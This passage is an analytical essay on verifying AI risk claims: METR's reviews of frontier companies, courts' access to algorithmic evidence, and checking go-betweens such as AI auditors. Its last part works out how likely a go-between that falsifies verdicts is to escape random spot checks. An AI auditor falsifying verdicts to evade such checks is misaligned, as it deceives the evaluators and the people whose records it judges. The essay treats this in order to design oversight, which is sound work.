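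Readers of a final review can't see what the exchange with the company changed. An earlier version of the 2025 review listed 23 issues and the published one lists 12, partly because Anthropic had fixed problems in the meantime. For part of a later Anthropic report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, and recommended the original. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that the evidence for that work included five passages Anthropic had removed from its public report.

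The terms changed further in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies' internal use of AI agents.

| | 2025 review | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI |
| Control over the reviewers' text | Anthropic reviewed it before publication | Companies saw a draft a week ahead but had no right to approve it |
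| Control over confidential facts | Anthropic could check for leaks | Each company decided which of its facts the report could include |
| Redactions | Marked in Anthropic's own report | Noted only if the reviewers thought them highly relevant |

Companies therefore lost the power to approve the report but kept control of much of the evidence in it. Until they had approved the use of their information, they could also leave without public notice. Because such departures were secret, readers can't tell whether any company left, so they can't treat a departure as a bad sign the way buyers treat a seller's silence about its goods.

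METR also acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions. It challenged redactions only when it thought the case was fairly strong, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant to its main assessment. Each choice may have been reasonable, but together they probably make the public account more favorable to the companies than the private evidence is.

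Later negotiations put the new terms in doubt. Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the secrets a company most wants to protect can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model's risk. The two companies also choose their own reviewers.

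### Access through the courts

A court can order access that a company would refuse. But the person asking usually has to show why they need the evidence, which may be impossible without first seeing it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) argues that this circular requirement often decides whether a case can proceed.

Parties disputed access to the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets DNA evidence, in 24 proceedings. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. In 2015 a California court considered the published descriptions of the method and existing validation studies sufficient, though the program's developer had produced much of that evidence.

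In 2021, a New Jersey court ordered access to a DNA analysis program's code after the defence pointed to a similar program called FST. Another court had earlier forced the release of FST's code, and an audit showed that the program left out some of the DNA data, which could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The documentation had given no sign of this, so nobody could have found the fault by reading descriptions of the method.

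Courts may also decide that the hidden material is irrelevant. Canadian officials described Chinook, software that presents visa applicants' information to immigration officers, as an organising tool that makes no decisions. A Canadian court accepted this and did not order the release of the officers' working notes. The spreadsheets the officers had worked from were deleted daily. The Home Office defends its asylum summaries in much the same way, so a claimant who wanted to see one in court might face the same objection, although a Canadian ruling doesn't bind British judges.

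The side that holds the evidence can stay in control even after a request for access succeeds. In *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI, OpenAI gave the news publishers' lawyers two virtual machines for searching its training data. The newspaper said it had spent more than 150 hours gathering evidence when the programs and results on one machine disappeared, and each side blamed the other. Under a later arrangement, OpenAI itself searches the data for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. These searches can miss paraphrased articles, and the publishers have to rely on OpenAI to find evidence against itself.

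Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges, drawing on the legal ideas of relevance, proportionality and necessity. It relies on the fact that one kind of access can often replace another. A company that won't release a whole dataset might instead provide a representative sample, supervised testing or controlled access to its logs. The right substitute depends on the claim. A representative sample could show how often an asylum tool leaves out important facts, but someone contesting a single refusal needs the summary and transcript from their own case.

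### Who checks the go-between

A go-between's report is also an output whose context the evaluator can't see. Someone who doubts Anthropic's risk report and turns to METR's review is still relying on a document they can't verify, though METR has less reason to flatter Anthropic. Using another go-between to check the first helps only if the new check is easier or the new checker can make different mistakes.

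Narrow questions make the check easier. In Rowstron's test of the system on its own code, it answered all six simple questions correctly, such as whether any file imported a particular library. Its broad judgements about other projects changed from one run to the next. "Does the record mention a penicillin allergy?" has a definite answer, and a person with access can verify a "yes" by looking at one line. If the question is "Is this note accurate?", the go-between has to decide what counts as accurate. But narrow questions cover only what the evaluator thought to ask, so some should be about omissions, such as whether the record contains any current prescription that the note doesn't list.

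A second inspector adds little if it makes the same errors as the first, and AI models often share errors. Two inspectors who receive the same incomplete file from the owner will both miss whatever it lacks, so they should get the material separately where they can.

Independence also depends on who appoints and pays the inspectors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no shares in the company they audit, and that auditors face credible oversight. Trust in the audit then depends on trust in the overseer. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the US government's centre for AI safety, a supposedly independent part of the Commerce Department, were reporting informally to the White House.

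Spot checks by an informed person let the evaluator estimate how often an AI auditor is wrong. Suppose the auditor judges 2,000 confidential summaries, and a doctor with access to the records re-examines 60 of its verdicts, chosen at random after the auditor has signed them. If all 60 are right, the auditor's error rate is probably no higher than about 6%. The evaluator still has to trust the doctor, but only to do a small and well-defined task that another doctor could repeat.

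Random checks also deter falsification. If someone rechecks one verdict in ten, a go-between that falsifies 20 verdicts has about a 12% chance of escaping notice. One that falsifies a single verdict has a 90% chance, so rare but serious lies need a different safeguard.

When a record describes a person, that person is often best placed to check it and has a strong interest in finding any error. An asylum claimant, for example, could check their own summary directly if the Home Office released it.
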